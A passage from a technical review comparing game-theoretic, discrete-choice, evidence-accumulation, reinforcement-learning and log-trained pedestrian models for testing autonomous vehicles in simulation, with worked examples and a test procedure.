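It is also unclear whether the AV can measure rationality, because a pedestrian with a low λ looks the same from outside as one whose payoffs the AV has wrong. In the third encounter, the pedestrian was 2.6 metres to the side of the car. If she set off at once at 1.2 metres per second, she could clear its path in about 3.0 seconds, while the car, at its initial speed, would take 3.6 seconds to arrive. Someone in a hurry might have judged that gap acceptable. The AV would have braked either way, but if it labelled her irrational, it could wrongly expect random behaviour from someone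 who is walking purposefully across.

### When the extra parameters are worth having

A builder who currently draws actions from a mixed equilibrium should switch to quantal response. If all the payoffs are fitted to recordings, the switch adds no parameters, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. If some payoffs are fixed, as in GSFM, it adds one parameter, λ.

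The simulator should draw the action once and keep it until the situation changes. If it redraws every half second, a pedestrian with a 3% chance of stepping out on each draw will step out in about one in six three-second encounters. The builder should also check the most dangerous situations by hand, as in the example of the car 1.4 seconds away, because a model can fit the data well on average and still have pedestrians step in front of cars that will hit them.

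Level-k reasoning is useful for simulating misunderstandings, such as two road users who each expect the other to stop, and for testing an AV that estimates other road users' levels. The tester must specify what share of the population reasons at each level. Recordings rarely contain enough misunderstandings to estimate these shares, so the tester should report results separately for each pairing of levels instead of combining them into one collision rate.

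The dual accumulator is worth using only if the test depends on hesitation and the data include the time people took to decide. The builder then has to convert the model's steps into seconds and let the car keep moving during the deliberation. *A variant of the dual accumulator model of strategic (game-theoretic) deliberation* (Markkula, 2020) provides open Python code to start from. If the test depends only on who goes first, solving the quantal response equilibrium directly gives practically the same answer as the Leeds version.

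Fitting separate parameters for each person requires many encounters with the same person, which simulator experiments can provide but street recordings usually can't. These parameters are useful for testing an AV against varied pedestrians. The builder should give each simulated pedestrian a whole fitted set, because the parameters are related. In the Leeds data, pairs with a high weight on time tended to have a low value of *c*, so drawing the two values independently would create pedestrians unlike any in the experiment.

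## Comparing the game with other kinds of pedestrian model

A payoff matrix is only one way to decide what a simulated pedestrian does. Alternatives range from a few lines of rules to neural networks trained on weeks of recorded driving, and some also include a game. A builder should know what each model requires and which behaviours it can produce before spending months fitting payoffs.

### The walker that comes with the simulator

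CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has its own pedestrians, called walkers. Each map needs a navigation file that marks where walkers can go, and CARLA's *Generate Pedestrian Navigation* lists pavements, crosswalks and grass as the defaults. The program decides at random, once for each walker, whether that walker may cross roads, using a probability the tester sets.

When a walker's route in CARLA leads from the pavement onto the road, the walker stops and checks for traffic. It sets off if no vehicle is within 6 metres and otherwise keeps waiting. The check ignores speed, so the walker steps out even if a car 7 metres away is travelling at 30 kilometres per hour. That car will arrive in 0.8 seconds, while the walker needs about 2.5 seconds to cross a lane. A car that has stopped 5 metres away to give way can also keep the walker at the kerb. CARLA's route-building code adds this check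 only at the first step onto the road, so the walker doesn't stop to look again before the second lane.

Once the walker is moving, a crowd-navigation module steers it around obstacles. According to CARLA's *WalkerNavigation.cpp*, the module receives each vehicle's position and size, but not its speed. These walkers need no data and are good enough to fill the pavements in the background. They are a poor choice for testing how an AV gives way, because the module can't distinguish an AV that slows down early from one that doesn't.

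### Discrete-choice models

Logit models are a type of discrete-choice model. In *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017), Pascucci, Rinke and colleagues fitted a logit model to half an hour of video from the same Hamburg street used for GSFM's payoffs. In their model, drivers can carry on, decelerate or accelerate. Pedestrians can carry on, react prudently (by slowing down or turning to walk alongside the car's path) or react aggressively (by speeding up or taking the shortest way across).

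In Pascucci and colleagues' model, road users choose again every half second, whereas in GSFM they choose once per conflict. Pascucci and colleagues projected everyone's path 8 seconds ahead and recorded a conflict at every moment when a pedestrian and a vehicle would come within 5 metres of each other, which gave them 2,814 moments from 409 conflicts. They looked at what each person was doing 1.5 seconds later, to allow for reaction time. On the 30% of the data they held out, the model mispredicted 23.1% of the drivers' reactions and 31.3% of the pedestrians'.

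These error rates look worse than GSFM's, but the task was harder. The published tables again allow a comparison with always guessing the most common reaction in the held-out data.

| | Model | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 76.9% correct | 56.0% correct |
| Pedestrians | 68.6% correct | 40.1% correct |

The logit model beat the constant guess by 21 and 29 percentage points. GSFM beat the guess by only 5 points for cars and did worse than the guess for pedestrians. Some of the logit model's advantage comes from people's tendency to keep doing what they are already doing, because its inputs include each person's current acceleration. The odds that a car decelerates rather than carries on are 5.7 times as high when it is already braking at 1 metre per second squared as when its speed is steady. Pascucci and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the moments from one conflict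 together when they split the data into fitting and test sets. If they didn't, the model was tested on moments half a second away from ones it had been fitted to.

A pedestrian simulated with a logit model reacts to the AV, since the car's acceleration is one of the model's inputs. But she has no expectations about the driver, except any that the coefficients reflect from the recorded data. Each side also decides separately, so both can briefly give way to each other, as people in shared spaces often do. The model's typical error with drivers was failing to predict courtesy, when a driver slows for someone he could have passed.

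Even so, logit models are hard to beat, as one model's second place in the Leeds experiment also suggests.

### Evidence accumulation

Neither a logit model nor a payoff matrix predicts when the pedestrian will set off. Evidence accumulation models do. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence for an action and acts when the total reaches a boundary. In the most common version, the drift–diffusion model, the evidence *D* changes over a short time d*t* by

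d*D* = μ d*t* + σ d*W*

where μ is the drift (the average rate at which evidence comes in), σ is the amount of noise and d*W* is a random step. A model with one boundary predicts only when someone acts. With two boundaries, such as "cross" and "wait", it also predicts which action they take.

Suppose the boundary for crossing is 1 and the noise is 0.5. If a wide gap gives a drift of 2 per second, the pedestrian starts crossing after 0.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18 seconds. If a doubtful gap gives a drift of 0.5 per second, she takes 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. Harder decisions therefore take longer, and their timing varies more. If the car starts braking before she decides, the drift rises and she decides sooner.

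*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons suggest that accumulation describes the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a fixed threshold does, but accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds. Most of the publications did not test their model on new data, and most of those that estimated parameters pooled all the participants. A simulation that uses these pooled parameters represents only an average pedestrian, and its noise combines the variability within each person with the differences between people.

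These models usually cover a single decision to start crossing. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) extends this to pedestrians who face a stream of cars. It combines a visual cue of collision risk with a separate model of the time people take to set off, and includes a simulation tool.

### COMMOTIONS

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, put several of these ideas into one model, known as COMMOTIONS after the research project at Leeds. They started from five habits of real drivers and pedestrians that they wanted the model to reproduce:

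- Drivers speed up to claim priority.
- Drivers brake harder than they need to, and stop short, to encourage a pedestrian to cross.
- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians also slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped.

At each step, the simulated road user gets a noisy reading of the other's position and estimates position and speed from it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. It then considers small changes to its own speed or acceleration. The value of a change *a* is

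*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) · *V*(*a*, *b*)

where *b* is what the other might do, which is to pass first or second. These values accumulate, and the road user makes a change when its total exceeds that of changing nothing by a set threshold.

The terms *V*(*a*, *b*) form a payoff matrix. The probabilities come from applying the quantal response formula to what the other side stands to gain and how it has moved so far. They also depend on *a*, so the driver in the model stops short because he can work out that braking harder will make the pedestrian more likely to go now, which lets the driver move again sooner.

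Markkula and colleagues tried many simpler versions. One that scored each action by its payoff half a second ahead reproduced only two of the five habits. Adding reasoning about the other road user's intentions wasn't enough to produce the two driver habits, which appeared only when the model valued the whole future of passing first or second. The fifth habit, slowing before a car that isn't yielding, needed noise in perception, because uncertainty about the TTA makes the pedestrian slow down. If she needs 2.5 seconds to cross and perceives a TTA of 3 seconds as 4, she still crosses safely, but if she perceives a TTA of 2 seconds as 3 and crosses, she is hit.

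They describe the half-second version as the classical game-theoretic view, but its failure does not count against models like GSFM. GSFM's payoffs depend on the outcome of the whole encounter, which makes them closer to the long-term values that succeeded. GSFM lacks the habits for other reasons, mainly because its players decide only once.

The final model also predicted well who would go first in the Leeds experiment without being fitted to those trials, though the main text gives no error figure to compare with those of the fitted models. Markkula and colleagues excluded parameter settings that left a simulated road user permanently stuck, and a builder would have to do the same. They write that mechanistic modelling "is approaching its limits here" and see machine learning as the natural alternative, but warn that training a model to stay close to recorded paths doesn't guarantee human-like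 interaction.

### Reinforcement learning under human limits

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel, Wintersberger and Oulasvirta, September 2026) uses it to train a simulated pedestrian in CARLA. The idea is that a learner with human limits on seeing, deciding and moving will behave like a human without anyone programming that behaviour.

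The pedestrian sees at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 metres, and her distance estimates are noisy. A Kalman filter turns them into estimates of speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 seconds she chooses to stop, walk (1.2 metres per second), run (3 metres per second) or step back (2 metres per second), and each change takes effect after a random delay that averages 0.35 seconds. She earns 40 points for reaching the other side and up to 5 for progress. She loses 120 points if she is hit and 0.2 every second, and there are smaller penalties for near misses, running and stepping back.

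These rewards serve the same purpose as the game's payoffs, and the designers also chose them by judgement. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb for the full minute of an episode loses 12 points. If no better gap were coming, and ignoring the smaller penalties, her best choice would be to cross whenever the risk of being hit was below about 35%. Discounting later rewards lowers that threshold, but it stays far above any risk a real pedestrian would take.

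Wang and colleagues checked the model against ten behaviours that field studies and experiments have documented:

| Stage | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before crossing | Hesitating more in dense traffic |
| | Accepting a gap after a wait that she refused at first |
| | Accepting more gaps when the TTA is longer |
| | Accepting more gaps in front of faster cars at the same TTA |
| | Setting off sooner if a yielding car approaches slowly |
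| | Setting off sooner if a yielding car stops further away |
| While crossing | Giving up and going back to the kerb |
| | Running or stepping back from danger |
| Strategy | Crossing all lanes at once in light traffic |
| | Crossing lane by lane in dense traffic |

Wang and colleagues report that their model reproduces all ten effects, which no earlier model in their comparison does. They mostly checked the direction of each effect and not its size, and some of the checks are weak. To test impatience, they repeatedly offered simulated pedestrians the same gap and found that the cumulative share who had accepted it rose with waiting time. A cumulative share can never fall, so a model in which pedestrians accept each gap with a fixed 10% chance would also pass. Dense traffic had only a slight effect on running, which could be due to chance.

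The crossing results were better than those of CARLA's own walker.

| | Crossed | Did not cross | Hit by a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, training map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New model, unseen map | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New model, unseen map after more training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| CARLA's walker, training map | not given | not given | 23.3% |

The model performed well on a previously unseen map. But its simulated pedestrians were still hit in one crossing out of 13, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not realistic. The cars in these runs did not yield to pedestrians, so an AV that brakes would hit fewer. A tester would still have to work out whether the AV could have avoided each collision.

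The simulated pedestrian learned among cars that never yielded, so it also has no experience of drivers who respond to its actions. When Wang and colleagues continued the training in slower, lighter traffic with drivers who yielded more, the pedestrian ran and stepped back less. Someone testing a cautious AV should probably continue the training in similar traffic.

Wang and colleagues write that researchers have tested game-theoretic and other explanatory models mainly on starting to cross or in simplified settings. This is true of most of the games covered so far. Johora and Müller did compare GSFM with whole recorded paths, but its pedestrian never reconsiders, and her payoffs ignore how long she has waited. The comparison is also biased because all ten behaviours it uses are the pedestrian's. None concerns whether drivers respond to her as real drivers do, which a game is meant to model.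 The comparison also doesn't include a game model.

### Agents learned from driving logs

AV companies have recorded enormous amounts of traffic, from which a neural network can learn to move every road user at once. The AV company Waymo runs the usual benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *UniMM* (2025), a program gets one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next 8 seconds. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the recorded speeds, distances and positions on the road are more likely given those 32 versions.

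*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced SMART-R1, a model that first imitates recordings and then improves by reinforcement learning. SMART-R1 scores 0.7855 on the 2025 challenge leaderboard, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The scoring changes every year, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

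A model with a higher score can still produce more unrealistic crashes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a network trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, plus a little human data. The network scored 0.755 and the agents 0.725, but the network had the higher collision rate.

A tester can also learn little about pedestrians from the score. In the 2025 version, its time-to-collision measure covers only vehicles. Eight seconds is long enough to cover a crossing but often too short to include the wait before it. Agents score higher for matching what happened, but a tester wants to know what people would have done if the AV had behaved differently.

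Controlling the pedestrian is another difficulty. A tester may need the pedestrian to step out half a second later, but *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* notes that most models at the top of the leaderboard lack such controls. The paper's own model has them and scores 0.7145. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains agents to reach goals the tester sets. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses agents that follow instructions, so a simulated person can get out of a parked car or bend down to pick something up. This helps with events that are rare in the logs, but the person's reactions then depend on how well the agent imitates people in situations with few recordings.

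### When a payoff matrix is the right tool

The game is often recommended because it needs little data and its decisions are easy to explain. Both are true, but the logit model shares these advantages. GSFM's weights come from about 70 scenes, and the logit model comes from half an hour of data from the same street. In the worked example, the car yields because 8 is more than 5.5. Logit coefficients are about as easy to interpret, while a neural network offers nothing comparable.

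A game model makes each side's choice depend on the other's, which a logit model cannot do. This matters most when the AV drives differently from the people in the recordings, for example by always yielding. With a game, the builder can change the car's payoffs and work out the pedestrian's response, whereas a logit model or a neural network needs new recordings or new training. GSFM has this advantage for the pedestrian but hardly for the leading car, whose choice reduces to a threshold rule.

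A payoff matrix is therefore a good choice when the test is about who goes first, at low speed, between an AV and one or a few pedestrians, and when people's expectations of the AV matter to the test. If the AV will creep forward or hesitate, a single game is too coarse, and COMMOTIONS or the reinforcement-learning pedestrian is a better starting point. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that researchers need to go beyond both game theory and models in which one driver merely responds to the other. If the aim is only to find software faults, realism may not matter much. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares much simpler test pedestrians, including ones that act at random, by how much of the AV's behaviour they trigger.

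### Combining them

COMMOTIONS already combines a game with noisy perception and evidence accumulation. Its forerunner, *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions* (Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021), included evidence accumulation but not a game, because each road user assumed that the other would keep its current speed.

Dang (2026), in *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, combines models in two ways. The AV described earlier, which estimates a pedestrian's rationality, uses quantal response inside a decision process with incomplete information. For crowds, Dang changes the social force model so that the push from each neighbour depends on risk and uncertainty as well as distance. An approaching car then pushes a pedestrian harder than a nearer person who is walking away, whereas in the plain model the nearest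 person pushes hardest and may push the pedestrian towards the car.

A hybrid that needs fewer resources would suit many builders. The game determines who goes first, an evidence accumulation model supplies the delay before the pedestrian moves, and the program runs the game again if the AV clearly changes speed. Log-trained agents can drive the surrounding cars. The ten behaviours then make a useful acceptance test. This approach is in line with the advice of Camara and colleagues to combine experimental findings with machine learning.

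In the table, "of the ten" refers to Wang and colleagues' own count.

| Kind of model | Data needed | Behaviours covered | Can the reasons be read off? | Ready for closed-loop use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game (GSFM) | About 100 recorded scenes | Who goes first, passing behind a car; no change of mind | Yes, by comparing payoffs | Yes, near the speeds in the recordings |
| CARLA's walker | None | 3 of the ten | Yes, from its rules | Yes, built in |
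| Discrete choice | Half an hour of busy traffic | 3 of the ten | Yes, from its coefficients | Needs a movement model |
| Evidence accumulation | Timed crossings, often from experiments | 3 of the ten, and when people set off | Mostly | Needs a movement model |
| COMMOTIONS | Experiments to select and check versions | Five habits of drivers and pedestrians | Partly, as many parts interact | Yes, after removing settings that get stuck |
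| Reinforcement learning under human limits | No recordings for training, but long runs in a simulator | All ten, mostly in direction only | The rewards, but not single decisions | Yes, in CARLA, with too many collisions |
| Agents learned from logs | Days or weeks of driving | Common behaviour; rare conflicts are doubtful | No | Yes, for short runs, often with little control |

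## Running the simulated pedestrian against the vehicle under test

In Johora and Müller's GSFM, a host agent calculates the car's action and the pedestrian's best response together, and the simulator makes both act accordingly. In a test, real driving software controls the car instead. The simulated pedestrian still responds to the car action that the game predicts, which may differ from what the automated vehicle does.

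Replacing the simulated car with the AV also removes the simulation's emergency stop, because only cars have one in Johora and Müller's 2022 equations. Only the AV can then correct a wrong guess.

### When the AV does not yield as predicted

Suppose an elderly pedestrian walks towards the road at 1 metre per second, which the simulator classifies as slower than normal. She is 2 metres from the kerb and 4 metres from the middle of the AV's path. The AV is 12 metres from the point where their paths cross and travelling at 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), so both will get there in 4 seconds.

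With the 2022 payoffs, a car in this position gets 5.5 from continuing and 8 from decelerating. The game therefore predicts that the AV will yield, and the pedestrian continues. But the AV's software doesn't use these payoffs, and it may, for example, predict that people will stop at the kerb. If the AV and the pedestrian both keep their speed, they collide.

The obvious remedy is to play the game again at every step. The table shows what happens if neither side changes speed.

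| Time | AV to crossing point | Pedestrian to middle of path | Car's payoff: continue | Car's payoff: decelerate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 4 m | 5.5 | 8 | AV yields |
| 1 s | 9 m | 3 m | 5.5 | 8 | AV yields |
| 2 s | 6 m | 2 m | 7.2 | 8 | AV yields |
| 2.5 s | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 8.8 | 8 | AV continues |

The payoffs depend on the car's speed but not on whether it is braking, so the repeated game gives the same wrong answer until the car is very close. If the pedestrian then takes 0.35 seconds to react and halves her speed every half second, she walks another 0.85 metres. She stops 0.65 metres from the middle of the car's path, which still puts her in front of a car 2 metres wide.

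It works better to let the simulated pedestrian respond to what the AV actually does. The follower in a Stackelberg game should see the leader's action, but here she sees only a prediction of it. A car following GSFM's braking formula would lose about half its speed in one second. If the AV has not slowed by then, the program can set the AV's action to "continue", and her best response is to wait. She then stops just short of the kerb.

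The same rule fixes the opposite error. If she walked at normal speed, the car's payoff for continuing would be 16.5, so the game would predict that the AV drives on, and she would wait. But a polite AV would also stop, and in a one-shot game both would stay still until the run ended. If the program detects that the AV has slowed, she crosses.

### Emergency reactions and different beliefs

Some people notice the danger only after stepping out, so the simulated pedestrian also needs a way to escape. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* describes one design to copy, a reinforcement-learning pedestrian that can run or step back at any decision.

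Agents can also learn evasive manoeuvres from recordings. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained vehicle and pedestrian agents on 336 real encounters in which the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. They then trained the agents further in CARLA, where the agents override the autopilot whenever the time to collision falls below 5 seconds. The average position error was 7 centimetres.

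A limit of 5 seconds is too high for a pedestrian who also plays a game. In the example above, the pedestrian and the vehicle start 4 seconds from the crossing point, so the learned reaction would take over before the game had any effect. Pu and colleagues' pedestrian also learned alongside a vehicle that was trying to avoid her, but a faulty AV may not try to. A pedestrian who always jumps out of the way can hide an AV's failure to brake, so testers should count her escapes as well as the collisions.

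Pedestrians also differ in what they expect of an AV. A builder can give each one a probability *p* that the AV will yield and let her choose the action with the highest expected payoff. With GSFM's payoffs for the pedestrian in the example, these are:

- **Continue:** 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*)
- **Wait:** 3(1 − *p*) − 50*p*
- **Pass behind:** 2(1 − *p*)

She waits only if *p* is below about 2% and continues only if it is above about 96%. In between, she walks round behind the AV, so nearly every unsure pedestrian would do this. She avoids waiting because she gets −50 when both sides slow down. This penalty doesn't distort her choice when she knows the car's action, but it makes waiting look very bad when she doesn't. If the builder replaces her −50 with 0, she waits unless she is at least 96% sure that the AV will yield.

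With that change, varying *p* produces useful differences in pedestrian behavior. A pedestrian who has learned that AVs always stop will step out in front of one, as Millard-Ball predicts, while a newcomer will wait for clear signs of braking. The distribution of *p* has to come from observing how people behave when they encounter AVs.

### A fault in the AV or in the pedestrian?

When a run ends in a crash, the tester needs to know whether the AV could have avoided it and whether a person could have behaved like the simulated pedestrian.

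| | A person might have done this | Hardly anyone would have done this |
|---|---|---|
| **The AV could have avoided the crash** | Fault in the AV | Probably a fault in the AV, but the crash rate is too high |
| **The AV could not have avoided it** | Check whether the AV should have slowed earlier | Artefact of the pedestrian model |

In the example, the AV is 6 metres away when the pedestrian steps off the kerb. If the AV reacts in half a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it stops within 3.3 metres. Failing to stop is therefore a real fault, although most people would have avoided the crash by waiting at the kerb. Fixing the pedestrian model would reduce collisions but leave the fault in the AV.

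When it is unclear whether the AV or the simulated pedestrian caused a crash, the tester can rerun the encounter with a simple, careful driver model in the AV's place, using a realistic reaction time and braking limit. If that driver crashes too, the pedestrian model is more likely the cause. The tester can also keep the AV and swap in a different pedestrian model from the same starting point. A crash that occurs with only one pedestrian model needs a closer look before anyone changes the AV.

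Some researchers check that failures are valid as part of the search for them. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversarial car on a simulated two-lane highway and rewards it for causing valid failures, using a reaction time and limits on acceleration and braking to exclude impossible ones. A pedestrian version would need its own limits, such as how suddenly the pedestrian can turn or start running.

A physical test can rule out errors in the simulated vehicle. For *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), researchers recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times with a real AV at limited speed. The AV reacted too late in 73.3% of the runs in which a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, and failed to change its path in 60% of the runs with an accelerating scooter. The researchers conclude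 that their scenarios expose physical risks and not just simulation artefacts. The results support this for the vehicle, but the researchers staged the pedestrian's movement, so the test can't show how often real people step out like that.

### The test procedure

1. **Choose the encounters.** Set the street layout, the AV's speed and its TTA when the pedestrian appears. Start the AV far enough away for any early braking to influence her. Include situations close to the point where the game's prediction changes, since wrong guesses are most likely there.
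2. **Draw the pedestrians.** Give each one a complete set of fitted parameters, a walking speed and a belief about the AV. Use the same pedestrians for every version of the AV, so that differences in the results come from the AV.
3. **Run each combination several times.** Also run the AV once without a pedestrian, to measure how much time the encounter costs it. Save the random seed, the game's prediction and the AV's actual action.
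4. **Take several measures.** Each of the four in the table below can mislead when used alone.
5. **Rerun and sort the crashes and near misses.** Do this before calculating any rates.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of runs with contact | Depends heavily on whether the pedestrian can escape |
| PET | The full spread, especially the lowest values | A high value may mean that the AV braked far too early |
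| Who crossed first | Share of runs in which the pedestrian did | Changes with the starting distance |
| Hard braking | Share of runs above a set deceleration | A brief touch of the brakes counts as much as an emergency stop |

The tester can also compare the game's saved predictions with what the AV did. If the predictions are often wrong, the simulated pedestrians' beliefs don't fit this AV, and the tester should find out whether real people would make the same mistake.

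### A worked case from Leeds

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, January 2026) follows much the same procedure. Its pedestrian model, COMMOTIONS, combines noisy perception with reasoning about what the driver will do. Unlike GSFM, COMMOTIONS is not a payoff-matrix game, because it never solves a fixed table of actions for an equilibrium. The same testing procedure would work equally well with a game.

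The experiment compared COMMOTIONS with CARLA's own walker, and ran each against CARLA's simple rule-based controller and against Autoware, a complete open-source driving system with its own perception and planning. The AV approached a zebra crossing at 30 kilometres per hour. The pedestrian appeared 2 metres from the kerb and 4 metres from the middle of the lane when the AV's TTA was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds. Each combination of pedestrian model and controller had 20 runs per TTA. For COMMOTIONS, these were four runs with each of five randomly drawn individuals.

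COMMOTIONS pedestrians had no collisions with either controller, although 160 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 1% or 2%. CARLA's walkers had several collisions, mostly at TTAs of 10 and 14 seconds. The share of COMMOTIONS pedestrians who crossed before the car rose from about 10% at a TTA of 6 seconds to nearly 100% at 18 seconds, while CARLA's walkers showed no clear trend. At a TTA of 6 seconds, CARLA's controller braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in over 80% of runs with CARLA's walker. With the COMMOTIONS pedestrian, it did so in fewer than 20% of runs at every TTA.

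Wang and colleagues take the rising trend as a sign of realism. The percentages themselves are harder to judge. In the earlier Leeds experiment with human drivers, every pedestrian at the zebra crossing went first when the gap was 5 seconds or more. Those pedestrians were already stepping up to the kerb, and the drivers knew they had to give way, whereas CARLA's controller does not actively yield. Even so, 10% at 6 seconds is low enough that it should be checked against the behaviour of people facing the same vehicle before anyone relies on it.

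### Searching for the risky encounters

The researchers then looked for dangerous encounters between CARLA's controller and 100 simulated individuals. For each individual, they searched for the TTA between 6 and 18 seconds that gave the lowest PET. Each search used 60 steps of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical curve to the results so far and uses it to choose the next value to try.

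Eight of the 100 individuals had an encounter with a PET below 1.5 seconds, the limit for a critical encounter. These encounters mostly occurred at TTAs of 6 to 10 seconds, and the same individual at the same TTA was often safe in other runs. The search looked for the worst result each individual could produce, and most runs were safer, so eight in 100 is not the share of encounters that are dangerous.

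The limit is also stricter than it may sound. Wang and colleagues measure PET as the time between the two road users passing the point where their paths cross. If they time the centre of each, a pedestrian who crosses first with a PET of 1.5 seconds clears the car's path only about half a second before its bumper arrives.

### Tuning the braking distance

Finally, they tuned the distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop, trying values from 4 to 25 metres. A value was acceptable only if every encounter in the tuning set had a PET of at least 1.5 seconds and no braking above 2.5 metres per second squared. Among the acceptable values, they chose the one that delayed the AV least.

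They did this with three tuning sets of equal size. The first contained the low-PET encounters, and the second random COMMOTIONS individuals at random TTAs. The third used a rule-based jaywalker (Muktadir and Whitehead, 2022) who may dash out, freeze in the middle of the road or turn back. They then tested each version of the controller on the same 100 COMMOTIONS encounters.

| Controller | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
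|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on low-PET encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the AV on low-PET encounters removed every PET below 1.5 seconds. Tuning on random encounters gave slightly better averages but left some critical cases. Tuning on the jaywalker made the AV overcautious, with a much longer braking distance and five times the time loss of the version tuned on low-PET encounters.

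The comparison favours COMMOTIONS, because all 100 test encounters use COMMOTIONS pedestrians and include the eight used for tuning. Only the controller tuned on the jaywalker faced an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. Wang and colleagues didn't run the reverse test, which would show whether an AV tuned on COMMOTIONS hits people who dash out or freeze. They also don't report the tuned braking distances, so other teams can't check them directly.

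Another problem is that the tuned AV can hardly ever have stopped, even though pedestrians have priority at the crossing. Its average time loss of 0.05 seconds adds up to 5 seconds over 100 encounters. A car that stops from 30 kilometres per hour and speeds up again, both at 2.5 metres per second squared, loses about 3.3 seconds, so 5 seconds allows for only one and a half full stops. The tuning doesn't penalise an AV for making pedestrians wait, and a pedestrian who waits until the car has gone produces a comfortable PET. Anyone who copies the method should add the pedestrian's delay, or the share of runs in which she crosses first, to the tuning goal.

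### Traffic simulators made of level-k drivers

Engineers had tested AV controllers against game-theoretic models of drivers, rather than pedestrians, well before the Leeds study. Their simulators use level-k reasoning, in which each driver assumes the others reason one step less deeply and responds accordingly.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) simulates a three-lane highway. Level-0 drivers brake for a car ahead and never change lanes. Level-1 drivers are trained by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of level-0 drivers, and level-2 drivers are trained in traffic made up of level-1 drivers.

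The researchers tested two controllers. One treats the AV as the leader of a Stackelberg game with the two cars behind it. The other searches a decision tree of its own next two actions, assuming that everyone else keeps the same lane and speed. In level-0 traffic, neither controller let another car into the safety zone around the AV. The researchers then mixed 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, and ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds for each traffic density. In this mixed traffic, both controllers had frequent safety-zone violations, often because the AV and another car moved into the same gap at once.

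This weakness did not show up in level-0 traffic because level-0 drivers never change lanes, which is close to what the decision tree assumes. The researchers also used the simulator to tune the decision-tree controller in traffic of 20 cars. Tuning reduced the share of runs with a violation, meaning an intrusion into a safety margin and not necessarily a crash, from 31.8% to 27.5%. These figures are useful for comparing settings but are weak evidence about real highways, because the proportions of the three driver levels came from an experiment with economic games.

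*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to junctions without signals. Its level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary and so drives aggressively. Level-1 drivers are therefore cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive. Groups of level-1 cars sometimes got stuck, and groups of level-2 cars sometimes collided. To make the simulation fast enough, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate these decisions, and it chose the same action in 97.8% of test cases.

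One of the two AV controllers estimates each driver's level and adapts to it. The other yields to any conflicting car within a fixed distance, initially 14 metres. Over 2,000 runs per condition on a small road network, the adaptive controller did better overall, but it had the advantage of using the same driver models as the simulated traffic. The simpler controller had fewer collisions in very dense traffic than in moderate traffic, but only because it kept yielding and often failed to get through within the 300-second limit. A tester who counted only collisions would have wrongly concluded that it performed better in very dense traffic.

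The best yielding distance depended on the other drivers:

| Yielding distance | Result |
|---|---|
| 6–7.5 m | Good among cautious drivers, poor with aggressive or mixed ones |
| 7.5–11 m | Worst in all traffic |
| 11.5–13 m | Good in all traffic |
| Above 13 m | Too many standoffs |

A developer who tuned the AV only among cautious drivers might choose 7 metres and then get many collisions among less cautious drivers. The same could happen with pedestrians, so a test population needs people who keep walking as well as people who wait.

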